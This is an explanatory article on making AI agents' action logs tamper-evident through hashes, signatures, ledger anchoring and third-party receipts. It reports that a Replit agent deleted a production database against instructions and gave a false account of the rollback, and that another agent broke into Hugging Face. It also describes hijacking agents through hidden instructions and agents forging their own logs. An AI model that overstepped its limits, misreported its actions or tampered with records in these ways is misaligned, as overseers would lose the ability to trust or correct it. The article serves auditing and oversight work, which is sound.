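# Recording AI agent actions on blockchains and federated ledgers as tamper-evident audit trails

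## Why an AI agent's own log is weak evidence

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little human approval for each step. Companies use agents to write and run code, change databases, send email, move money and pass work to other agents. The organisation that runs an agent, called its operator, normally keeps the log of what the agent did. After an accident or a dispute, that log may be the main evidence, and the operator may have the most to lose from what it contains.

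Several research groups and companies propose a remedy in which software signs a record of each action, computes a short fingerprint of the record, and publishes the fingerprint on a ledger that no single party controls, such as a blockchain. Anyone who later receives a record can check whether it matches its fingerprint. Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning that outsiders can detect an alteration even though the operator can still make one.

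### What an agent does, and who can change the log of it

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a proposal in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as an email tool with an address and an attachment. The software around the model reads the proposal, may check it against rules or ask a person, and then runs it. The software then feeds the tool's result back to the model, which proposes the next step. An agent can also delegate a task to another agent, possibly one that belongs to a different company.

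*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) counts tool calls, approval decisions, delegations and outside effects as agent actions. It logs the proposal, the command that ran and the change that followed separately. This separation matters if an agent proposes deleting a test file but the command that runs deletes a customer file, because an investigator who has only the proposal will miss the accident.

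In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent's log that misleads even though nobody has edited it. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email in March 2026, the agent's log records the tool used, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, and a confirmation that a user clicked in the agent's own chat window. But the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has none on file for that email. An auditor with only the agent's log would count the email as approved. Zhao argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, and agents often record their own approvals.

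An agent can change its own log if its tools can reach where the log is stored. A coding agent that can run commands on a machine, for example, can usually edit or delete files there, including logs. The operator can also change the log, because the operator administers the storage, the recording software and the signing keys. An intruder who takes over the agent or an administrator's account can make the same changes that the agent or administrator could. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) concludes that evidence about agents should not rest only on changeable records inside an environment the agents can influence.

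Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company that offers software development online, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent. When he asked what had happened, the agent's replies described unauthorised commands, a "panic" over empty query results, and a breach of the instruction to wait for human approval. According to the replies, a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work.

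It did work, and Lemkin posted the correction on 19 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The article also reported an earlier complaint that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced a stricter separation between development and live databases. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it.

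The Replit case shows how much of a public account can rest on text that a model generated after the event, some of it false, though neither outlet reported that anyone had tampered with a log. In discussing the case, Bindschaedler and colleagues say a proper inquiry would have to establish which tool call ran, which safety rule evaluated it, and whether a human approved it. Restoring the data can also discard part of the conversation that an investigator would want to read, because a rollback reverts database changes and the "AI conversation context" together, according to Replit documentation quoted by the technology news site The Stack.

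The problem gets worse as an agent takes more actions. An autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July 2026 when it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, as the software developer Brian Kuan noted in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*.

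### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

The fingerprint in these schemes is a hash, a short value of fixed length that a public formula computes from any piece of data. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wrote that a good hash function must be easy to compute, and that nobody should be able, in practice, to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-digit code that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes the whole code, which then begins 185f8db3. If a file still matches the hash that somebody stored last year, it is the same file, byte for byte. As Brömme stresses, the match doesn't show who wrote the file, whether they had permission, or whether its contents are true.

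A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the sentence "paid 90 dollars to supplier B", and anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if an intruder without the private key changes 90 to 9, but it succeeds if the signer makes the same change and signs again. A signature therefore helps others detect changes made to a log by anyone without the private key, but does little to reveal changes made by the key holder.

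A toy rule makes the next two tools easy to follow by hand. Suppose an agent makes payments of 40, 90, 60 and 20 dollars. Start from 0. For each payment, multiply the previous result by 7, add the payment, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The first result is 40. The second is 40 × 7 + 90 = 370, which leaves 79. The third is 31 and the fourth is 43. Each result, or link, depends on every payment up to that point, and a log built in this way is a hash chain. (As protection the toy rule is worthless, because a payment of 187 in place of 90 also gives 79, which is a collision. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256.)

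| Payment | Link in the original log | Link after someone changes 90 to 9 and recomputes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 90, later 9 | 79 | 95 |
| 60 | 31 | 46 |
| 20 | 43 | 51 |

If a forger changes 90 to 9 but leaves the links alone, anyone who repeats the sum gets 95 where the log has 79, and knows that something at or before that point has changed. In general, the link for entry *e_j* is *ℓ_j* = Hash(*e_j* ∥ *ℓ_{j−1}*), where ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) applies this formula to whole agent sessions. A server signs the first entry and, when the session ends, the final link. A checker then recomputes the links in order and reports the first entry that does not match. Without the server's key, nobody can insert, remove or reorder entries and still end on the signed link.

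Checking one payment deep inside a long chain may require repeating thousands of steps. A Merkle tree reduces the number of steps. It combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one value, the Merkle root, remains. Under the toy rule, the payments of 40 and 90 combine to 79, the payments of 60 and 20 combine to 52, and 79 and 52 combine to a root of 23. An auditor who holds only the root can check whether the payment of 60 belongs to the batch if the operator supplies the 60 and two helper values, 20 and 79. The auditor computes 60 × 7 + 20, which leaves a remainder of 52, and then 79 × 7 + 52, which leaves 23 and matches the root.

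The helper values form an inclusion proof. In a real tree the bottom row consists of hashes, so the operator can prove that one record is included without revealing its neighbours' text. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) showed that a proof for one of *N* documents needs only about log₂ *N* values, which is 10 for a batch of 1,024 and 20 for about a million.

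### Four ways to tamper with a log

Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish four operations that an attacker can try on a log: editing the content of an entry, deleting entries, reordering them, and equivocating, which means showing different versions of the same log to different people.

| Tampering | Does a signature on each record reveal it? | Does a hash chain reveal it? | Does a hash or root that an outsider already holds reveal it? |
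|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: 90 becomes 9 | Yes, unless the forger has the key | Yes, if the later links stay as they were; no for the last entry | Yes |
| Delete: the payment of 90 disappears | No, the other signatures remain valid | Yes in the middle of the log; no at the end | Yes |
| Reorder: 60 and 20 change places | Only if each signed record includes its number or time | Yes, if the links stay as they were | Yes |
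| Equivocate: the bank sees 90, the auditor sees 9 | No | No, each version is consistent | Yes, if bank and auditor compare against the same value |

A hash chain is weakest at its end, because no later entry contains the hash of the last one. If someone deletes the final payment from the example, the links 40, 79, 31 remain and form a shorter but still valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encountered this gap when they tampered with test logs.

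Equivocation, in which an operator shows different versions of the log to different parties, is harder to catch because each version is valid on its own. To detect it, the bank and the auditor have to compare their copies or look up the hash in the same public place. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent sessions, uses another existing defence, in which several independent witnesses sign each new state of the log before anyone accepts it. An operator who wants two versions must then get the witnesses to sign both.

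### Why the chain needs an outside copy

The right-hand column of links in the payment table shows the result of a careful forgery. The operator holds the whole log and the formula is public, so after changing 90 to 9, the operator can recompute the links as 95, 46 and 51, sign the new entries, and hand over a file in which every sum is correct. This takes little time. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built took about 48 microseconds per entry with the hash chain switched on, and at that rate an operator could rebuild a log of 10,000 entries in about half a second. Help Net Security gives the example of an operator who deletes a Tuesday's embarrassing entries and seals the chain again, which leaves the file consistent.

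An outsider who receives only the file therefore has no evidence that it is the original. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) states that a signed, hash-linked log is tamper-evident only relative to a trusted copy of its latest hash. If the bank wrote down the latest hash, 43, on the evening of the payments, it can detect the forgery because the operator's log now ends in 51. The bank needs no other part of the log. Help Net Security describes a witness that periodically stores only the number of records and the hash of the newest one, and adds that a witness controlled by the operator is not convincing to anyone else. Anchoring means publishing a hash or Merkle root on a system outside the operator's control. It has to happen before the forgery, because an operator who edits the log first will anchor the edited version.

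Haber and Stornetta faced the same problem in 1991, with a time-stamping service instead of the operator. They modeled their scheme on the laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A client sends the hash of a document to the service, which returns a signed certificate containing a number, the time, and data from the previous certificate. The service cannot post-date a document, because it does not yet know which requests will come just before the later date. It cannot back-date one either, because other clients already hold the certificates that would have to contain the document's hash. Its only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

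They also suggested that a company could add the hash of every document to a daily log and have only the log time-stamped each evening. By the time anyone knew which documents were incriminating, it would be too late to change them. This is probably the best argument for routinely anchoring an agent's records, because the operator seldom knows on the day of an action which record will matter.

A newspaper can serve as the outside copy, and one did for years, but its readers must trust the publisher to print the same hash in every copy and the time-stamping service to accept every request. Consensus removes the need to trust any one publisher. It lets several computers agree on one order of entries even if some of them fail or cheat. Suppose four companies each keep a copy of a ledger, and one insists that the latest link is 51 while the other three hold 43. Under a protocol such as PBFT (practical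 Byzantine fault tolerance), the three can settle on 43, because a group of four can tolerate one cheat. Bitcoin's participants, who do not know each other, compete to add the next block of entries and accept the chain with the most computing work behind it. In both cases the computers agree on which entries the ledger holds and in what order, but they do not check whether the agent really paid 90 dollars.

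Today's agent logs descend fairly directly from work done in 1991. In 1992 Bayer and colleagues added Merkle trees and suggested publishing each day's root hash in a newspaper advertisement. They also described a company that chains its own accounting records and sends only the summary hash to outsiders, which is nearly the design that agent recorders use now. Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and printed its hashes in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts (2020). The same account traces how Bitcoin, whose founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta, replaced both the time-stamping service and the newspaper with a network of competing computers. In the 2010s, Certificate Transparency used Merkle trees in public logs of the certificates that identify websites. In August 2026, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a standard log format for AI agents to the Internet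 Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards. The format links records with SHA-256 and leaves signatures optional.

### Entries written after a takeover

A copy of the log kept on another machine protects entries already written. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) shows how far this protection extends when an attacker captures the machine that writes the log. In its method, that machine holds a secret key that changes with every entry. After entry *j*, the machine hashes the current key to get the next one, *A_{j+1}* = Hash(*A_j*), and destroys *A_j*. Each entry carries a code that depends on the hash chain and the current key. A trusted second machine holds the first key and can check every entry. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only key 501 and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so the intruder cannot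 forge the first 500 entries.

This stops a forger who arrives late from passing off a recomputed chain, but it doesn't stop an owner who secretly copied the first key at the start, because every later key is derived from it.

There is no remedy for entries written after the takeover. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of the work, explains that the attacker controls what the machine writes from then on. Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion; it can only guarantee that the trusted machine will detect it once the two are in contact again. Preventing deletion requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey let the designer choose how often the machines are in contact. If an attacker might take over the machine once a minute, it should send its entries at least once or twice a minute.

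Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the same boundary for AI agents, but it rests on Schneier and Kelsey's expectation that a takeover would be exceptional. An agent that can run commands on its recorder's machine may have an intruder's access from the start, without breaking in. Moving the recorder to a machine the agent cannot reach addresses this problem.

Anchoring a log to a ledger does not protect against a dishonest operator, who controls the recorder from the start and can also leave an action out of the log altogether. Brömme describes a simple fraud in which a compromised recorder suppresses the real message, hashes a harmless substitute and anchors that hash. Every later check of the substitute against the ledger would succeed.

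## What one action record contains

An action record is a structured entry with separate fields for the facts about an agent's action. Suppose a purchasing agent at company A receives an invoice for 4,200 euros from company B, checks it against a company rule, obtains a finance manager's approval and pays through a banking tool. If someone disputes the payment a year later, an investigator will need the record to show which agent paid, what software and model it ran, what it sent to the bank, who approved the payment and what the bank replied.

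### One payment, field by field

The table lists the facts of the invoice payment and where two formats store them. The first format is the Agent Audit Trail draft by Sharif, which uses JSON, a text format made of names and values. The second is the Agent Flight Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| Fact | Invoice payment | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Company A's purchasing agent | agent_id, mandatory | Identity of the recorder, and of any agent that delegated the task |
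| Software | Release 3.4.1 | agent_version, mandatory | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and packages |
| Model | Name and version | model_id, optional | No field of its own |
| Action | Bank transfer | action_type, mandatory | Proposed call and executed call, stored separately |
| Input | Payee, account, amount | Hash of the tool's parameters, mandatory for a tool call | Full content in a separate store, with its hash in the record |
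| Output | Bank's confirmation | Hash of the reply, in a record of its own | Return value or change of state, stored like the input |
| Policy | Above 1,000 euros, one person must approve | policy_ref, optional, in decision records | Rule, verdict and policy version |
| Human approval | Finance manager, 10:02 | No field for a plain approval | Approver, text shown to the approver, time |
| Result | Paid | outcome, mandatory | Observed effect or error |
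| Time | 10:03 | timestamp, mandatory | Timestamp |
| Link | Hash of the previous record | prev_hash, mandatory | Hash of the previous record |
| Signature | Made with the recorder's key | signature, optional | On each batch sent to the ledger |

Sharif makes twelve fields mandatory, six of which appear in the table. The other six are random identifiers for the record and the session, the identifier of the previous record, the details of the action, a trust level for how well the agent's identity has been verified, and record_phase, which indicates whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

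The model's name is optional, so a record can satisfy the format without identifying the model that chose to pay. When the name is present, the recording software filled it in, and an auditor can't check it from the record. Msebenzi (2026), in the rival draft *The evidence. Family*, states that its records do not prove which model, prompt or software produced an action.

The record_phase field shows whether a record was made before or after the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires two records of a payment, one before it with the decision to allow it and one after it with the result. Both can have the outcome "success", which in the first record means that the agent had permission to go ahead and in the second that the transfer went through. An auditor who counts successes without checking the phase could count a payment that the bank never made.

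The phase is also only the recorder's own statement. In the draft's sample trail of six records for a 500-pound transfer, the record for a sanctions check has the phase "pre_execution" but gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check ended.

### Policy, approval and reasoning

Bindschaedler and colleagues record each action as a single event with eight fields: intent, policy evaluation, human approval, execution, effects, context provenance, code provenance and delegation provenance. Context provenance covers the documents and tool outputs the agent used, each with its hash. If company B's invoice was a forgery with hidden instructions to the agent, an investigator could use this field to find the file. Delegation provenance identifies the agent that requested the task and points to the matching event in that agent's log, which helps if company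 A's agent was acting for an agent at another firm.

The two formats differ most on human approval. Sharif's has a field for a person intervening in or overriding an action, and a record type for the agent referring a decision to a person, but no field for ordinary approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the text the approver saw. If the finance manager's screen showed "pay routine invoices" and no amount, the approval is worth much less. They also recommend that a live system attach a signature or token tying the approver to that action, because otherwise the approval is only a line of text that the recording software wrote. The agent's log in Zhao's example of the unauthorised email contained such a line.

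Msebenzi proposes a way to check that the executed payment matches the approved one. The recorder hashes only the parts that define the action, such as the tool and its arguments, not the time or the result. The software that authorises actions hashes the same parts of the action it approved. If the manager approved 4,200 euros and the agent sent 42,000, the two hashes differ. Msebenzi acknowledges in the draft that no deployed recorder yet connects its records to a real earlier authorisation.

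Msebenzi also requires records of actions that a rule blocked, a person refused, or an error or time limit stopped. A log of only completed payments can't show that the approval rule ever stopped a payment.

Neither format stores the model's reasoning, the text that many models generate before they propose an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because, they argue, it varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Sharif allows an optional hash of the reasoning, which is useful only if somebody keeps the text. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on verifiable agent conversations does include reasoning traces, along with messages and tool calls.

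Leaving out the reasoning seems right for a dispute between companies A and B, which depends on what the agent sent and who allowed it. The Replit case also showed how unreliable a model's account of its own actions can be. The reasoning would be more useful to an engineer at company A who wants to find out why the agent accepted a forged invoice. Hashes of the documents the agent read only partly replace it, since they show which documents it read but not how it interpreted them.

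Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the one safety-rule check that mattered. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the policy field returned just the correct one. A search for the delegation behind a harmful action returned 13 matches in the plain log and one in the structured log. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the questions themselves and compared their system with plain logging, not with a mature audit product. The structured events also took more space, at 476 bytes each against 272 for the plain ones.

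### Many drafts, no standard

The Agent Audit Trail is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard, although its first page names the IETF and gives "Standards Track" as the intended status. The IETF's page for Sharif's March 2026 version lists it outside the streams through which the IETF and related bodies publish finished documents. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. According to the IETF's standard notice on every draft, it should be cited only as work in progress.

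The format is also still changing. The March version had eleven mandatory fields, and the August version added record_phase as the twelfth. A record that was correct in March therefore fails the August checks, and records have no field for the format version.

*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), another draft from August, lists seven competing drafts that define records of agent actions, including those by Sharif and Msebenzi. Counting Sahu's own, the one on agent conversations and one by Stone, at least ten existed by then. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise the Agent Audit Trail for lacking Merkle trees, blockchain anchoring, selective disclosure of single records, and an evaluation. Its August version includes an optional timestamp from an outside authority, which partly answers this criticism.

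The hash formula in the draft *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) covers only seven items: the record's number, the session, the type of action, the tool, the action's cost, the time and the previous hash. It leaves out the inputs and outputs, so the draft is wrong to state that changing any field of a record breaks the hash chain. If the inputs contain the payee and account number, company A could later replace company B with company C, and the log would still pass the draft's own checking procedure. The signature wouldn't reveal the change, because it covers only the hashes. An auditor should find out which fields a format hashes before relying on it.

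### The same payment must give the same bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and two programs can write one payment as different bytes. Both of these lines are valid JSON for the same amount:

```
{"amount": 4200.00, "currency": "EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":4200}
```

The same action record can be written as two different byte sequences, which have different SHA-256 hashes. If company A's recorder writes one version and the auditor's software rebuilds the record as the other, the check fails and the auditor sees signs of tampering where there was none. Canonical serialisation prevents this with rules that make every program produce the same bytes for the same data.

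Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such rules for JSON. A program removes the spaces between items, sorts the names, writes each number in one fixed way and encodes the text as UTF-8, a common way of turning characters into bytes. Both lines above then become `{"amount":4200,"currency":"EUR"}`. Sharif builds the link between records on this scheme:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

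To write record 5, the recorder puts all of record 4, including any signature, into canonical form, hashes the result and stores the hash in record 5 as 64 hexadecimal digits. If the recorder then signs record 5, the signature covers every field except itself, including the hash of record 4.

Amounts of money are difficult to record in this scheme because JCS treats every number as a floating-point value, a binary approximation with limited precision. Whole numbers above about 9 quadrillion may change. Rundgren and colleagues therefore want amounts written as text, such as "4200.00". But JCS leaves text unchanged, so "4200" and "4200.00" again give different hashes, and companies A and B must agree on one format. Sahu advises using text or whole numbers of a small unit, here 420000 cents. Sharif's sample payment has the amount as the plain number 500.00, which canonicalisation turns into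 500.

Other differences are harder to see. The é in a supplier's name can be one character or an e followed by an accent, and JCS leaves both forms as they are, so they give different bytes. An empty approval field and a missing one also give different bytes, so Msebenzi tells designers to leave out optional fields that have no value. If a record lists the payee twice, first as company B and then as company C, one program may read B and another C. Msebenzi requires checkers to reject such a record before hashing it.

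Bindschaedler and colleagues chose CBOR instead, a compact binary format that IETF's *RFC 8949 CBOR* (2020) defines. A person can't read it in a text editor, but it takes less space. The amount and currency above need 24 bytes in CBOR and 32 in canonical JSON. *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) describes three rules that give each value only one encoding. A program must use the shortest form that preserves a value, state the length of each text or list at its start, and sort the names.

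Bindschaedler and colleagues overstate the case when they say that deterministic CBOR eliminates the problems of JSON canonicalisation, among them unclear number formats, undefined order of names and variant accents. JCS already fixes the order of names and the format of numbers. CBOR keeps whole numbers and floating-point numbers apart even when they are equal. The whole number 4200 becomes the bytes 19 10 68, and the floating-point number 4200.0 becomes f9 6c 1a. Two programs that read the amount differently will therefore compute different hashes, although JCS would have given them the same one. CBOR doesn't merge the two forms of é either. McNally et al. (2025) propose stricter rules in *dCBOR* because the basic ones leave important choices to the developer.

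Either format works for an ordinary invoice with the amount in cents and an agreed list of fields. Unusual cases cause problems, and the best protection is probably a shared set of test records for which both sides' software must produce identical hashes.

Sahu avoids part of the problem by hashing the exact bytes of the previous log line, so the links can be checked without canonical rules, although the signatures still depend on them. Any change to a line breaks the link to it, even if a storage system only re-indents the line or reorders its names.

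### Guessing the amount behind a hash

Records often contain hashes instead of sensitive content, so that company A can show its log to outsiders without revealing what it pays its suppliers. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record, and writes that nobody can recover an action's content from its hash. That is true in practice for a long document, but an outsider can find an invoice amount by hashing possible amounts until one matches.

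A rival supplier that obtained the record of the payment and already knew company B's account number could find B's price by trying every possible amount. There are one million amounts from 0.01 to 10,000.00 euros. The rival would write out the payment order with each one, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record. Canonical serialisation makes this easier because each amount can be written in only one way. In Sharif's benchmarks, canonicalising a record takes about 0.1 milliseconds and hashing it about 0.01, so a million guesses would take less than two minutes. If the rival knew only that the payee was one of 500 suppliers, the search would take about 15 hours on the same machine, and less on several machines.

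In Sharif's sample trail, the hash of the payment's parameters begins d4735e3a265e16ee, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single character "2". The input is evidently a placeholder, but anyone who tries short inputs will find it at once. A neighbouring record also gives the payment amount, 500 pounds, in plain text as a cost estimate, which defeats the purpose of hashing the parameters.

Even when a record's content is encrypted, an outsider without the decryption key can test guesses against a hash of the unencrypted version if the record includes one. The Flight Recorder encrypts payloads but records such a hash, and its designers describe no further protection for it. A payload with eight fields, including the text of an approval request and exact command parameters, is much harder to guess than an amount alone, but the difficulty depends on what the payload contains.

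The remedy is to add a secret random value, or salt, before hashing. The recorder stores Hash(salt ∥ 4200) instead of Hash(4200) and keeps the salt outside the record. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* explains this with a person's age. An attacker who hashes every plausible age soon finds a match for 25, but fails if the hash also covers a random 128-bit value, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such values to try for each age. To let an auditor check the invoice, company A hands over the salt and the amount, and the auditor recomputes the hash. Company A can't pass off a different amount by inventing a different salt, because it would have to find a collision.

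The salt must be secret as well as random. Sharif's format includes an optional random nonce, but it is meant to detect copied records. The nonce is visible in the record and is not included in the hash of the payment's parameters, so it does not make those parameters harder to guess.

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a proposed internet standard by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, applies the method to individual fields of signed JSON data. Each field gets its own salt, so company A could reveal the amount to a tax auditor and keep the account number hidden. If the fields shared a salt, an auditor who received it for the amount could use it to guess the account number.

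If company A loses the salt, the hash stays in the log and every link in the chain is still valid, but nobody can prove that the hashed amount was 4,200 euros, even if they know it was. Deliberately destroying the salt can erase personal data, but it also lets a dishonest operator hide what a record contains and claim the loss was accidental, because an auditor can't tell the difference. For payments, company A can guard against this by sending the salt on the day of the transfer to company B, which already knows the amount. Either company can then prove what the record contains.

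## Who signs the record

Company A's record of the 4,200-euro payment can have a valid signature and still be false, because a signature only shows which key signed the record. An attestation, which many protocols call a receipt, is an action record signed by a party that vouches for it. Its value depends on who holds the key and what that party could gain from a false record. If company A holds the key, it can sign a record of an approval that the finance manager never gave, but if only the bank holds the key, company A would need the bank's help or a stolen key to do the same.

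| Signer | Who could forge a record | Who could check the signature |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent, an intruder who takes it over, or its operator | Anyone with the agent's public key |
| The agent's runtime, using a shared secret key | Anyone with the key, including the operator | Only someone with the key, who could also forge |
| The operator's gateway | The operator | Anyone with the gateway's public key |
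| The receiving organisation | That organisation | Anyone with its public key |
| The called service | The service, or a thief with its key | Anyone with the service's public key |
| Protected hardware | Someone who extracts the key or exploits a flaw in the software inside | Anyone with the chip maker's public keys and the expected hash of the software |

### The agent and its runtime

An agent that signs its own records gives the weakest evidence. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reviews earlier receipt systems, including the Agent Passport System, in which the agent that carries out an action also signs the receipt. If hidden instructions in company B's invoice take over the purchasing agent, it can sign whatever the instructions specify, and every signature will be valid.

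The runtime, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls, is a better signer because it can keep the key away from the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses this arrangement to detect invented or misreported tool calls. After each call, the runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few facts from the output. It then computes an HMAC, a short code that depends on both the data and a secret key. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number, but not the key. If its answer describes a mailbox search that never happened, there is no valid receipt to cite. If the answer mentions five emails and the receipt lists three, the checking software flags the difference.

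Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial agent answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The reported overall detection rate of 91% looks too high, because the test had equal numbers of six types of error and their detection rates average 87%. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

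These receipts give an outsider no proof, because the same key creates and checks an HMAC. The bank can't check company A's receipt without the key, but once company A shares the key, either of them could have written the receipt. Basu accepts that anyone who obtains the key can forge receipts.

Another gap in the published formula is that the HMAC leaves out the result count and the extracted facts. It covers the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone could change the count in a stored receipt from three emails to five and the HMAC would still match, although Basu writes that such a change would invalidate it. An investigator who still had the tool's original output could find the change by recounting, because the HMAC covers the output's hash.

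Both weaknesses matter in a dispute with the operator, but not much for Basu's purpose, which is to protect a user from a model's mistakes when the operator is honest.

### The operator's gateway

A digital signature lets outsiders check a record with a public key that can't create signatures, but the operator still holds the private key used to sign. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires signed receipts that outsiders can check offline, whether an action was allowed, refused or postponed.

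Many designs put the key in a gateway, a separate program that the agent's tool calls must pass through. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* is one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It inspects each call and reply, can block either, and writes an audit entry. Its signed messages use an HMAC, so they have the same limit as Basu's receipts. The draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) also places the signer between agent and tool, but anyone with the signer's public key can check its receipts without contacting the operator.

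A gateway stops a hijacked agent from forging records, as long as the agent can't reach the gateway's machine or key. A second writer can also expose gaps in the first one's log. In Zhao's example, the agent's log lists three emails and the gateway's log lists four. But if the same administrators control both logs, they can make them agree.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a program, the authenticator, that makes a rewritten log harder to hide. It holds the credentials the agent needs for outside services, so every call to those services has to pass through it. The authenticator signs a record of each call with its own key and sends the service the latest hash of its log. In the payment example, the bank would therefore hold the outside copy that a hash chain needs. The protection is weaker for local actions. Editing a file on company A's own machine needs no outside credential, so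 the authenticator has to rely on the runtime's report and labels the record to show this.

In another draft on the IETF website, the operator issues each record and an independent custodian keeps it. The operator can't change a record after handing it over, but still decides what to put in it.

### The receiving organisation

When company A's agent sends a request to company B's agent, company B can keep a log that company A cannot edit. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, build such a log into a larger security system for agents from different organisations. Company B's software checks the signature on the request and the sender's certificate. It also compares the requesting agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions, and applies rules to each tool call. For every allowed call, it adds a signed entry to a hash chain. The entry contains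 the requesting agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs.

The paper's main result is that the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% with all the defences on. The gain came from the four layers that check identity, certificates, the agent's configuration and its permissions. The remaining layer, the log, "blocks nothing", as Nguyen and Husain write. For example, an attack that secretly replaced the agent's model succeeded every time without the configuration check and never with it.

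The log did flag one attack that the other layers had to let through, a single request that combined private data from two university offices. Some legitimate tasks look exactly the same, so a rule against such requests would have blocked them too.

The experiments covered 14 attacks on five models. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only some configurations and inferred the rest. The 11 attacks they measured in every configuration show a similar rise, from 40% to 80%. Everything ran in one process with one shared log, so the experiments didn't test how separate companies would compare their logs.

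Company B holds the signing key and can still rewrite its own log, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge. It could probably also invent a request from company A, because a log entry contains the requesting agent's identifier but not its signature. Storing the signed request beside the entry would prevent this, since company B doesn't have the agent's private key.

Company B is independent of company A, but it isn't neutral. If its log shows that it received the 4,200 euros, the entry is strong evidence, because company B would gain by denying the payment. An entry showing that company A's agent ordered twice as many goods is much weaker evidence, because company B profits from the larger order.

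### The called service

In a payment, the bank sees the agent's instruction directly and usually has no stake in the dispute between companies A and B. Figuera proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the receipt, and specifies a protocol for this, Sello. It is meant for cases in which one party owns the agent and another runs it. For example, if a hosting company runs company A's purchasing agent, Sello should let company A learn what the agent did even when the host controls the agent, its network connection and its logs.

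Company A first creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. It puts the public key in the agent's authorisation token, a signed file that the agent shows to services to prove it may act for company A. If the agent presented the public key separately, a dishonest host could substitute its own, and company A could not read the receipts. Changing the key inside the token would invalidate the token's signature.

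When the agent asks the bank to pay company B, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The bank checks the token's signature and takes company A's public key from it.
2. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and the result, which is success, error or denied.
4. It encrypts the receipt with company A's public key, so that only company A can read it.
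5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It sends the result to a transparency log, an append-only public record that outsiders check, and receives an inclusion proof.

To find its receipts later, company A computes the hash of the token and searches the log for every entry labelled with that hash. For each entry, it checks that the entry includes the name of the log it came from, verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the bank's public key in a register and checks the signature. It decrypts the receipt only after these checks. The hosting company is not involved in any of these steps.

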